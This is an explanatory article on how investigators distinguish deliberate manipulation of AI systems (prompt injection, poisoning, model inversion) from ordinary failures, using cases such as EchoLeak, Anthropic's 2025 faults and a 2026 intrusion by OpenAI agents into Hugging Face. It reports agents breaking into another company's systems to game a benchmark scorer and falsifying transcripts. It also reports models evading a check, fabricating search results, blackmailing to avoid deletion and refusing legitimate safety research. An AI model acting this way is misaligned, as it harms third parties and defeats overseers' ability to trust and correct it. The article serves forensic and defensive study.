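# How investigators tell whether an AI system was deliberately manipulated: prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion

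## What investigators must establish, and what evidence an AI system leaves

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has done harm. (The phrase also often refers to using AI as a tool in ordinary digital forensics.) The investigator works out what the system did and why, and must report findings that can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses this requirement to distinguish the field from everyday monitoring, which collects much of the same raw material, but as engineering data rather than as evidence.

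Manipulation is hard to establish because very different causes can produce the same harmful output. Suppose a company's email assistant, built on a large language model, sends the customer list to a stranger. The message in the sent folder would be identical whether an outsider hid an instruction in an email that the assistant processed, a programmer broke the code that looks up addresses, or an employee typed "send this to everyone on the thread" when the stranger was on the thread. In the last case, every part of the system did what its builders meant it to do.

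Only the hidden instruction counts as manipulation, meaning a deliberate act that changes what an AI system does or makes it reveal protected information. The other two are ordinary failures, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

### Where each kind of attack acts

A language model produces each response from its context window, which is all the text it receives: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents the software has fetched and the results of any tools it has used. This text arrives as one stream, with no separate channels for data and instructions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many of the security holes in language-model applications to this design. It compares the design to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a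 box meant for a name.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream. It is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page, message or tool result rather than from the user. An indirect attacker needs access only to something the system will fetch, not to the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one such vulnerability, EchoLeak, in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. An indirect injection leaves traces in the context window and in the text's source, such as a mailbox or a retrieval store (the collection of documents from which a system fetches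 text to put in the context window).

Data poisoning happens earlier, sometimes years earlier. The attacker places or alters training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the example of fake reviews added to a dataset to make a model favour certain products. Developers who train on scraped web pages can be attacked cheaply. NIST notes that some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The earliest real case NIST cites is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay kept learning from the people who talked to it, and Microsoft took it down within a day.

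Poisoning leaves traces in the training data and, in a form much harder to read, in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The context window at the moment of harm may show nothing suspicious. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If it was installed through poisoned data, it leaves two sets of traces, because the attacker has to tamper with the training data and later supply the trigger. An investigator who finds a strange phrase in the context window, and sees the bad behaviour stop when it is removed, could easily mistake the attack for prompt injection and never examine the training data.

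In model inversion, the attacker queries the system without changing it and reconstructs private training information from the outputs, such as people's medical histories in the Coalition for Secure AI's example. NIST points out that inverting an image classifier produces pictures that resemble the training images but cannot directly recover the images themselves. Model inversion is easily confused with training-data extraction, which makes a generative model repeat passages of its training data verbatim, and with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. All three attacks can work through the ordinary query interface, and the evidence is in the query log, if one was kept. Each query alone may look like normal use, so investigators have to look for a pattern across many queries.

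### Cause, intent and actor

To show that an AI system was deliberately manipulated, an investigator has to establish what caused the behaviour, whether somebody put that cause there on purpose, and who did it. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, noted that an AI system may do harm intentionally or not, and that an investigator must tie the event to the system, its owner or its creator. Choosing among those three can be hard because owners modify systems they bought and some systems go on learning after delivery.

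Cause, intent and the actor's identity each need different evidence. The best tool for establishing cause is often counterfactual replay, which means running the recorded input again with one element removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. One run is not enough, because a model can give different outputs to the same input. Investigators judge intent from how the element got there and what it looks like. White text on a white background, addressed to "the assistant", is hard to explain innocently. The records that help identify the actor are mostly unrelated to AI, such as account logins, payment details and the edit history of a shared document.

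Investigators can establish one finding without the others. For example, a browsing assistant might load a web page that quotes a typical prompt injection to teach readers about it, and obey the quotation. Replay will show beyond reasonable doubt that the text caused the behaviour, but the page's author attacked nobody. In another case, an attacker might plant an instruction that the model ignores on the same day that a software bug leaks the data. The attacker meant harm but did not cause the leak. Similarly, a model that reacts oddly to a particular phrase may have a planted backdoor, or it may have picked up the reaction from a quirk of its training set. NIST cites a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

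The word "attribution" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the step that links a behaviour to its likely cause. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "actor identification" under it, which is how security teams usually use the word. In a report, "attribution: high confidence" could mean either, so a reader may think the investigator has named a culprit when they have only identified a likely cause.

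EchoLeak shows that much can remain unknown even when all three questions appear to be answered. Researchers demonstrated the attack, so its origin and purpose are known, and the malicious email clearly triggered it. But Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories do not establish why the assistant complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or it may have recognised that they came from elsewhere and carried them out anyway. To determine which happened, an investigator would want the email as the system ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences. The two faults may need different fixes.

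### Ordinary failure as a live hypothesis

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list root causes that an investigator should consider: data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, tampering with the retrieval store, jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's restrictions), drift in the model's behaviour, and compromise of the supply chain. They add a null hypothesis, "benign but harmful behavior", in which nobody attacked the model and it produced a harmful output while working as designed. They include it so that the investigator does not begin by assuming an adversary.

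An accidental change in a model's behaviour can look like an attack. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. No attacker was involved. Ezell and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The explanation was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had every record. An outsider with only the chat window would have seen behaviour change abruptly, across many users, in a direction that somebody could exploit. Poisoned feedback data would fit those observations well, but so would innocent feedback from users who like agreement, which is known to produce sycophancy without an attacker.

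NIST plans separate guidance for two categories of AI incident, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May. "AI Under Attack" covers prompt injection, data poisoning, model inversion and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers hallucinations and operational failures, but also the use of a working model by criminals. The division makes sense for organising a response, but it does not separate deliberate acts from accidents, because a deliberate crime can fall under "Misuse or malfunction" if nobody compromised the system's security. Responders also have to know which category an incident belongs to before they can choose the right guidance, and the slides give examples of both categories but no test for classifying a new case.

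### What each party can reach

How well an investigator can classify a case depends on which records they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (August 2026) base their whole scheme on this and distinguish three levels of access.

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, its training data and the details of how it was trained. This is normally the developer. An investigator with grey-box access has the deployment's logs and settings, including prompts, the retrieval store and records of tool use, but can't see inside the model. A company that runs its product on another company's model has this level of access, which is probably the most common. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, as an outside regulator usually does at first. Security researchers use the same three terms for how much an attacker knows, so it is worth checking which meaning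 is intended. The levels are shorthand, since an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the system prompt.

Each level of access allows different tests. With the weights and training data, an investigator can estimate which training examples most influenced a behaviour, compare the weights with a known good copy, or search for a backdoor. With the deployment records, the investigator mainly matches logs to traces (the recorded sequences of inputs, outputs and tool calls), reconstructs the path an injected instruction might have taken, and replays what they can. With only inputs and outputs, the investigator probes the system from outside or experiments on a surrogate, a stand-in model that behaves similarly.

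The scheme's other half is an order of volatility, which ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears so that investigators collect the most perishable first. Conventional digital forensics has long had such a ranking, from processor memory down to archive tapes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-layer version for AI systems.

| Layer, from most to least volatile | What recovery depends on |
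|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory (the model's working state on the chip) | Instruments installed before the incident; mostly out of reach today |
| 2. The assembled context window | Whether the operator logged it; otherwise it usually goes with the request |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A capture that was running at the time |
| 4. Host memory and the agent software's running state | Conventional memory forensics, though tools for AI software are poor |
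| 5. Serving and inference logs | Whether logging was on |
| 6. The retrieval store | A prompt snapshot, since the contents keep changing |
| 7. Saved agent traces and agent memory | Whether the agent software records them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | Possession; stable, but closed to everyone else |
| 9. Training data and its history | The developer's cooperation; the most stable layer |

Regulation mainly affects layer 5, by requiring logs to be kept. Even so, investigators have little time to collect them. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some approved customers to store nothing unless the law required it.

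Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence at the top of the table vanishes unless somebody arranged in advance to keep it. The evidence at the bottom lasts and often explains the most, but the model's developer holds it. So the party harmed first is often least able to reach the evidence that would explain the harm. They call this the "volatility reachability inversion", which is unrelated to model inversion.

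The observation holds best for poisoning, where the decisive records are the training data and its history. It is weaker for prompt injection, where the decisive record is the context window, because a company that deploys somebody else's model can log most of what goes into that window. If the company cannot explain an injection, the more likely reason is that it did not keep the text.

### One incident, three conclusions

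Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the scheme with an invented incident. A regulated financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the customers' histories and a tool that can execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. Possible causes include poisoned fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset used to adapt a general model to a job), a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update and a weakness in how the system authorises transactions.

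With white-box access, the model's provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and reports this with high confidence. With grey-box access, the firm finds that the suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. With black-box access, the regulator can use a surrogate to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it cannot tell a fault inside the model from one in the inputs. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model, and it has no model version attestation, a verifiable record of which version produced the harm. The regulator therefore has low confidence in its conclusion.

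The example is a useful reminder, for anyone who has to read an incident report, that three honest reports on one incident could differ this much. It is weak evidence that the grades are right, because the story is invented and the provider's method finds the true cause only because it was written that way. The same paper warns elsewhere that the methods available to a provider are often approximate in large models, sensitive to assumptions and hard for anyone else to reproduce, and that investigators should treat the results as indicators and not as automatic proof. That warning fits poorly with a "high confidence" grade that rests on one such method.

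The provider's finding also concerns only cause. The examples would have influenced the model in the same way whether somebody planted them or a careless contractor scraped the fraudulent product's own marketing pages into the dataset. Calling them "poisoned" assumes intent, and the story doesn't identify who put them there. The unauthorised transaction needs its own explanation. If the policy checks ran as configured and the transaction went through, the configuration may have been inadequate, in which case an ordinary failure and an attack both contributed to the harm.

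Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their proposed workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

### What the Coalition for Secure AI asks operators to record

Much of the evidence in the upper layers exists only if operators decide beforehand to keep it. The framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, published in October 2025 is a detailed list of what to keep. For each interaction it wants:

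- the time, the identity of the user or machine, and an identifier that links events across sessions and services
- the full text of the prompt and of the response
- the name and version of the model
- the documents retrieved and the tools called
- the number of tokens (word fragments) processed, the response time, the model's confidence score and measures of drift

It adds system prompts with their version history, logs from the external services an agent calls, and a way to find out whether users' inputs later went into training data, which would matter in a case like Tay's. It says operators should keep the raw output, because they cannot count on regenerating it, and copy the evidence before they contain the incident. Copying first is important because its containment measures include resetting an assistant's memory and purging its conversation history, which may hold the evidence of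 an attack on the retrieval store or memory.

The framework gives little guidance on how to tell an attack from a failure. At triage, responders should "confirm security incident status", but the framework gives no criteria for doing so. It lists "operational failures" as one of the root causes to consider afterwards. One of its suggested questions for investigators is whether "the attacker" intentionally modified any of the prompts, which assumes there was an attacker. It also describes significant drift as a possible sign of either poisoning or a change in the environment.

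The sample playbooks have the same gap. The one for data poisoning runs a notebook that scans the training data for shifts in distribution and odd labels, with an anomaly threshold of 0.85. Then a person must "review anomaly scores and confirm poisoning likelihood". The playbook leaves the whole forensic judgement to that person and does not explain how to make it. The playbook for prompt injection scans for known adversarial templates and ends if it finds none, so it misses attacks that use new wording. The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its guide for stopping incidents and recovering from them, and a responder can often do both without knowing whether anyone meant harm, but an investigator has to establish intent.

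### Weighing an indicator

An anomaly score of 0.85 is not an 85% chance of poisoning. It is an indicator, an observation that is more likely if manipulation took place than if it did not. How far an indicator should move an investigator follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the investigator looks at the indicator. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator if there was an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it if there was an ordinary failure. The posterior odds are the odds of an attack after the investigator takes the indicator into account.

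Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the anomalies at a company are attacks and the rest are ordinary failures. Investigators find suspicious text in the context window in 95% of attacks. They also find it in 2% of ordinary failures, because harmless documents sometimes contain phrases that look like commands. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The posterior odds are therefore 47.5 to 99, so an anomaly with suspicious text has about a 32% probability of being an attack.

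Out of 10,000 anomalies, 100 are attacks, and 95 of those contain suspicious text. The other 9,900 are ordinary failures, and 2% of them, or 198, also contain suspicious text. So of the 293 cases with suspicious text, 95 are attacks, or about 32%. Many people expect a much higher figure from a test that good.

If a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 20 also flags the case, the odds rise from 0.48 to about 9.6, and the probability of an attack rises to about 91%. Independent means that, among ordinary failures, a case that sets off one test is no more likely than any other to set off the second, and that the same is true among attacks. Two scanners that look for the same phrases are not independent. The second will flag nearly the same 198 innocent cases as the first, so its likelihood ratio given the first result is close to 1, and the probability stays near 32%. A different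 kind of test, such as a check on who edited the document and when, is more likely to be independent.

The rule handles missing evidence as well, provided the investigator is careful about what is missing. If the complete context window survives and contains no suspicious text, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.98, about 0.05, and the probability of an attack falls from 1% to roughly one in 2,000. If the company never logged the context window, the investigator has observed nothing about the text, and the probability should stay where it was. (A log that somebody deleted the morning after is another matter, and may be an indicator itself.)

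This calculation depends on numbers that an investigator rarely has. The 95% and the 2% would have to come from a collection of known attacks and known failures on similar systems. Without one, "high", "medium" and "low" confidence are labels for a judgement, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves list measuring uncertainty in findings from surrogate models as an open problem. The share of anomalies that are attacks matters just as much. If it is one in ten, the suspicious text alone raises the probability of an attack to 84%. If it is one in a thousand, the same text raises the probability to under 5%, and adding the second test still leaves it slightly below 50%. To tell which case applies, an investigator needs to know how often the system misbehaves when nobody is attacking it.

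## Two incidents with no outside manipulator: Claude's faults in 2025 and the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026

In September 2025, after users of its Claude models had complained for weeks about bad answers, Anthropic published more technical detail about the failure than it usually does. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the bad answers to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models. According to Anthropic, nobody had attacked the service, but the faults produced several symptoms that an investigator could have mistaken for signs of an attack.

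### Three faults in Claude

| | Routing error | Output corruption | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August, worse from 29 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) |
| Ended | Fix from 4 September | Rollback on 2 September | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | No figure, only "a small subset of users" | No figure |
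| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code | The likeliest next word sometimes missing |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming, much larger context window. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing (how the service spreads requests across servers) made this far more common. In this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, and those on Google's cloud saw almost none.

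The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. A user could therefore get bad answers throughout one conversation, then open a new one and find Claude working again. Injected text has the same effect because it stays in the context window of one conversation and is absent from the next.

The other two faults affected the last step of producing text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random from the more likely ones. A bad setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. This looks the most like tampering of all the symptoms, because a backdoor or a hidden instruction could also make a model switch languages for no visible reason.

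The compiler fault occurred on TPUs, where the calculation runs across many chips. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes excluded from the selection. Anthropic had patched one form of this in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The patch had also been masking a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Some malware deliberately hides its behavior when it detects a debugger, so an investigator could have read the link to debugging tools as a sign of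 intent.

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries changes on a small group first, but these checks missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy, and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, they did not show the loss of quality that users were reporting. Users' reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

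Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when staff can open users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic reports that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The company therefore had complete access to its models but, for many of the failures, hardly any to the inputs and outputs. Submitted feedback fills this gap only partly, because users are probably more likely to report stray Thai characters than an answer slightly worse than last week's.

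### What identified the causes

Counterfactual replay, the natural test for injected text, could easily have misled an investigator here. Suppose a request goes to a wrong server 16% of the time, as in the worst hour, and every misrouted request visibly fails. An investigator deletes a suspicious sentence from a failed conversation and reruns the conversation through the router. The answer will be good 84% of the time even if the sentence had nothing to do with the failure. At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, it will be good more than 99% of the time.

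The investigator also has to run the unaltered conversation repeatedly. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reaching 95% takes 18 runs when *p* is 16% and about 370 when it is 0.8%. These are minimums, because a misrouted request did not always produce a noticeably faulty answer.

Investigators traced the failures by comparing when and where they occurred with what Anthropic had changed. The corrupted text began with a deployment on 25 August, appeared only on Anthropic's own TPU servers and ended with the rollback. It never appeared on platforms run by other companies. This difference is the most useful observation because poisoned training data acts through the model's weights, which are the same wherever the model runs. If a model prints Thai characters on one company's servers and not on another's,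 the weights are an unlikely cause. Injected text is also unlikely when people with unrelated prompts begin to see the same failure on the same day.

For the compiler fault, engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the wrong result with no user or prompt involved. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. This is about the strongest evidence of an innocent cause that investigators can get, but it isn't equally strong for every model. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and found that users' reports about Opus 3 were compatible with it. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

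The explanation also changed as the investigation continued. On 9 September Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a notice from Anthropic that listed two resolved faults with dates. On 12 September Anthropic's running status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, and five days later the post-mortem described three faults. A user who compared the first notice with the dates of their own problems might have wrongly concluded that the faults at Anthropic could not explain them.

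Most of this evidence helps explain what caused the failures but is little help in judging intent. A hostile employee who slipped a bad setting into a scheduled deployment would leave the same record: failures that start with the deployment, affect only some servers and end with the rollback. The evidence against sabotage is that the engineers had a documented reason for removing the old patch, the second bug was in a compiler that Anthropic had not written, and the damage fell on arbitrary requests with no obvious benefit to anyone. The last point is the weakest, because arbitrary damage would suit someone who only wanted to embarrass the company. Some users suspected instead that Anthropic was lowering quality to save computing power. Willison noted that the early notice responded to accusations against Anthropic, and in the post-mortem the company denies ever lowering quality because of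 demand, the time of day or server load. Producing Thai characters saves no computing power, so that fault fits the users' theory badly. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for most of the dates and percentages.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second case was a real break-in. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a swarm of AI agents and mentions a report to law enforcement. The company did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or an openly downloadable model that had none.

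The agents belonged to OpenAI, not to a hostile operator as both suggestions had reasonably implied. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had switched off some safeguards to measure this. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

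The two companies made the connection almost by chance. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the evaluation, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside storage account. This is strong evidence of who was responsible, because each company had found the same items in its own records before they shared their findings.

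Three investigations followed, each with access to different evidence. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own logs. Its staff first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines, and later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. OpenAI had the records of its own research systems and hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings.

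The third investigation examined the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on an internal OpenAI service.

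OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

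### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face inferred a motive from what the agents did. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were taking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

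After examining the agents' recorded reasoning, Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the prescribed way. (An agent's "belief" here means what it stated in its recorded reasoning.) Some 700 agents therefore broke into another company's systems to look for a way around this check. OpenAI had not implemented it, and by the investigators' understanding, the agents could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks.

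The two accounts of motive overlap. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI classifier judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. Searching private datasets is consistent with either motive, so Hugging Face could hardly have used its logs to tell which one an agent had.

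### Whether an outsider steered them

Hugging Face's logs could not settle this either, because an agent following a criminal's orders could send the same requests as one acting on nobody's orders. OpenAI's records are much more informative. They show that the agents were given ordinary benchmark tasks, with instructions to use one particular vulnerability in one target program and a warning that other routes would fail. The instructions did not mention attacking Hugging Face.

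The recorded reasoning then shows the behaviour developing in steps. The agent that started the main message board spent hours on its task, concluded that it was impossible, noticed other agents at work and posted a request for ideas. It was probably right that the task was impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had one of these targets. OpenAI found the same pattern in May, when agents on unrelated training tasks could not reach a file they needed and started leaving each other notes. If an outsider had ordered the cheating, it would not normally be concentrated among agents with impossible tasks.

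To check how complete their data was, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the recorded action that created each one. From this they estimate that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity, which also limits how much an outsider could have written.

A careful outsider could still have manipulated the agents, because those that read the board and acted on what they found there were open to indirect prompt injection. In the sample of 100 agents, 25 had joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them a job. An outsider who could write to the board would not have needed 70,000 messages, since one good suggestion made early might have been enough. Some agents later began to sign their messages cryptographically, but such a signature shows only that two messages have the same author, not whether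 that author is an agent or a person. None of the three investigations reports any sign of such an outsider.

Poisoned training data is harder to exclude. It would fit both the recurrence in May and the absence of any outside instruction in July, and OpenAI and METR had agreed on a scope that did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI offers a possible innocent explanation. The research agents had trained during a period when they had an unintended message board and internet access, and they may have picked up the habit then without anyone planning it. This is plausible, but nobody has yet publicly tested it. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and that it expects this to take weeks or months.

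The agents' purpose is the best evidence against an outside manipulator. In thousands of messages they discussed how to satisfy a scorer, and a thief has no use for a passing mark on ExploitGym, though a thief would value the four private code repositories they copied. To fake this purpose, an attacker would have had to give hundreds of agents a false motive and keep it consistent across millions of words of reasoning. But persuading them that the theft would help them pass would have been easier, and would have left reasoning much like what METR read.

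### How far to believe the agents' records

All of this depends on the kind of records that the agents were trying to falsify. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some succeeded. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the recorded tool calls include some that differ from what the agent ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, and they argue that if agents had managed large, invisible forgeries, some of middling quality should also have turned up. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the agents got better at forgery gradually and that the search would have caught the middling cases.

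It is partly reassuring that, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents tampered to deceive the automated scorer and not human readers. They also showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. The reasoning is therefore probably a more authentic record than the actions in this incident, whereas an investigator would normally trust security footage over a suspect's statements.

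Most of the transcripts lack a small amount of activity, and an unknown fraction stop early. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the service that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially changed the board, but they cannot rule it out.

The investigators gave most of the material to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, instead of reading it themselves. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. In its first analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol did not say explicitly that this was deceptive, and in a second it suggested that the first had exaggerated the matter. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no deliberate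 deception by the model but could not rule it out.

OpenAI supplied the data, attested that the transcripts were complete as recorded, and had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators write that, apart from the removals they flag, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they admit they weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The account is best supported where someone else's records agree with it. For example, the credentials match, and the transcripts show agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reports cutting them off.

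### When the model suspects an attack

A smaller example shows why investigators should ask how a model interpreted its situation. In a test, Claude Opus 4.5 received web search results in which the testers had planted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic. Claude made up different search results and reported those. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay that describes the case from Anthropic's own published assessment, a closer look indicated that the model had interpreted the planted text as a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. Without knowing this, an investigator could conclude that Claude had lied to protect its maker.

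The harm in this case came from a defence, because Claude rejected the planted text and then misinformed the user. Replay would also have misled an investigator. Removing the planted text should make the invented results disappear, which is what an investigator expects after a successful injection. The remedy for a successful injection is to make the model more suspicious of what it reads, and here that could have made things worse. The essay gives a similar example in which Claude models refused to help with certain safety research. This looked like self-interest until Anthropic found that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to bypass its restrictions.

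The essay uses such cases to argue for model forensics, its term for investigating why a model took a harmful action. It separates a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knowingly violated the user's intent. The harmful action alone does not show which one occurred, and the difference affects which fix will work. If a model deletes monitoring code by mistake, a filter that asks for confirmation before deletions will probably solve the problem, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will look for a way round the filter.

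An investigator reads the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then changes the situation to see which hypothesis predicts the result. In one study the essay describes, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library, but a checking tool blocked the commit because the library was already full of errors. In 13% of runs the model evaded the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning mentioned that fixing everything would be a lot of work. If reluctance to do the work was the cause, the model should evade the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If the model had intended to deceive, it should have chosen a narrower review of its work after cheating, but the researchers never saw it do so. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the model might have recognised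 the test or misunderstood the choice of review.

Written reasoning is only a starting point, because a model may write down a motive that has little effect on what it does. The essay cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmail a person who threatens to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they carried out the blackmail. By contrast, Hopman and colleagues cut the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing one line of the prompt, which told the model to consider its own ability to continue pursuing its goals.

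The essay lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have benign explanations. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list doesn't show how often an alarming case is benign. The essay also uses "benign" broadly, to include a model that put so much weight on finishing its task that it took risks the user would not have accepted.

The Hugging Face intrusion, in which 700 agents broke into the company, was not a mistake by the essay's definitions. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and one reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The intrusion still counts as an ordinary failure rather than manipulation, because no person set out to cause the harm.

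To test the agents' motives as the researchers tested Kimi's, investigators would have to run the agents again with changes such as a solvable task or no message board. According to the essay, incidents are often impossible to reproduce, particularly when a model has been dealing with live outside services. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model at all, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. This was a sound way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators had to infer the model's motives from what its agents had written.

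## Prompt injection: the Cline software release of February 2026

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had the agents' transcripts and found no sign of an outsider behind the agents. In the Cline case, somebody clearly acted deliberately, but none of the published accounts includes a transcript of what the AI agent did.

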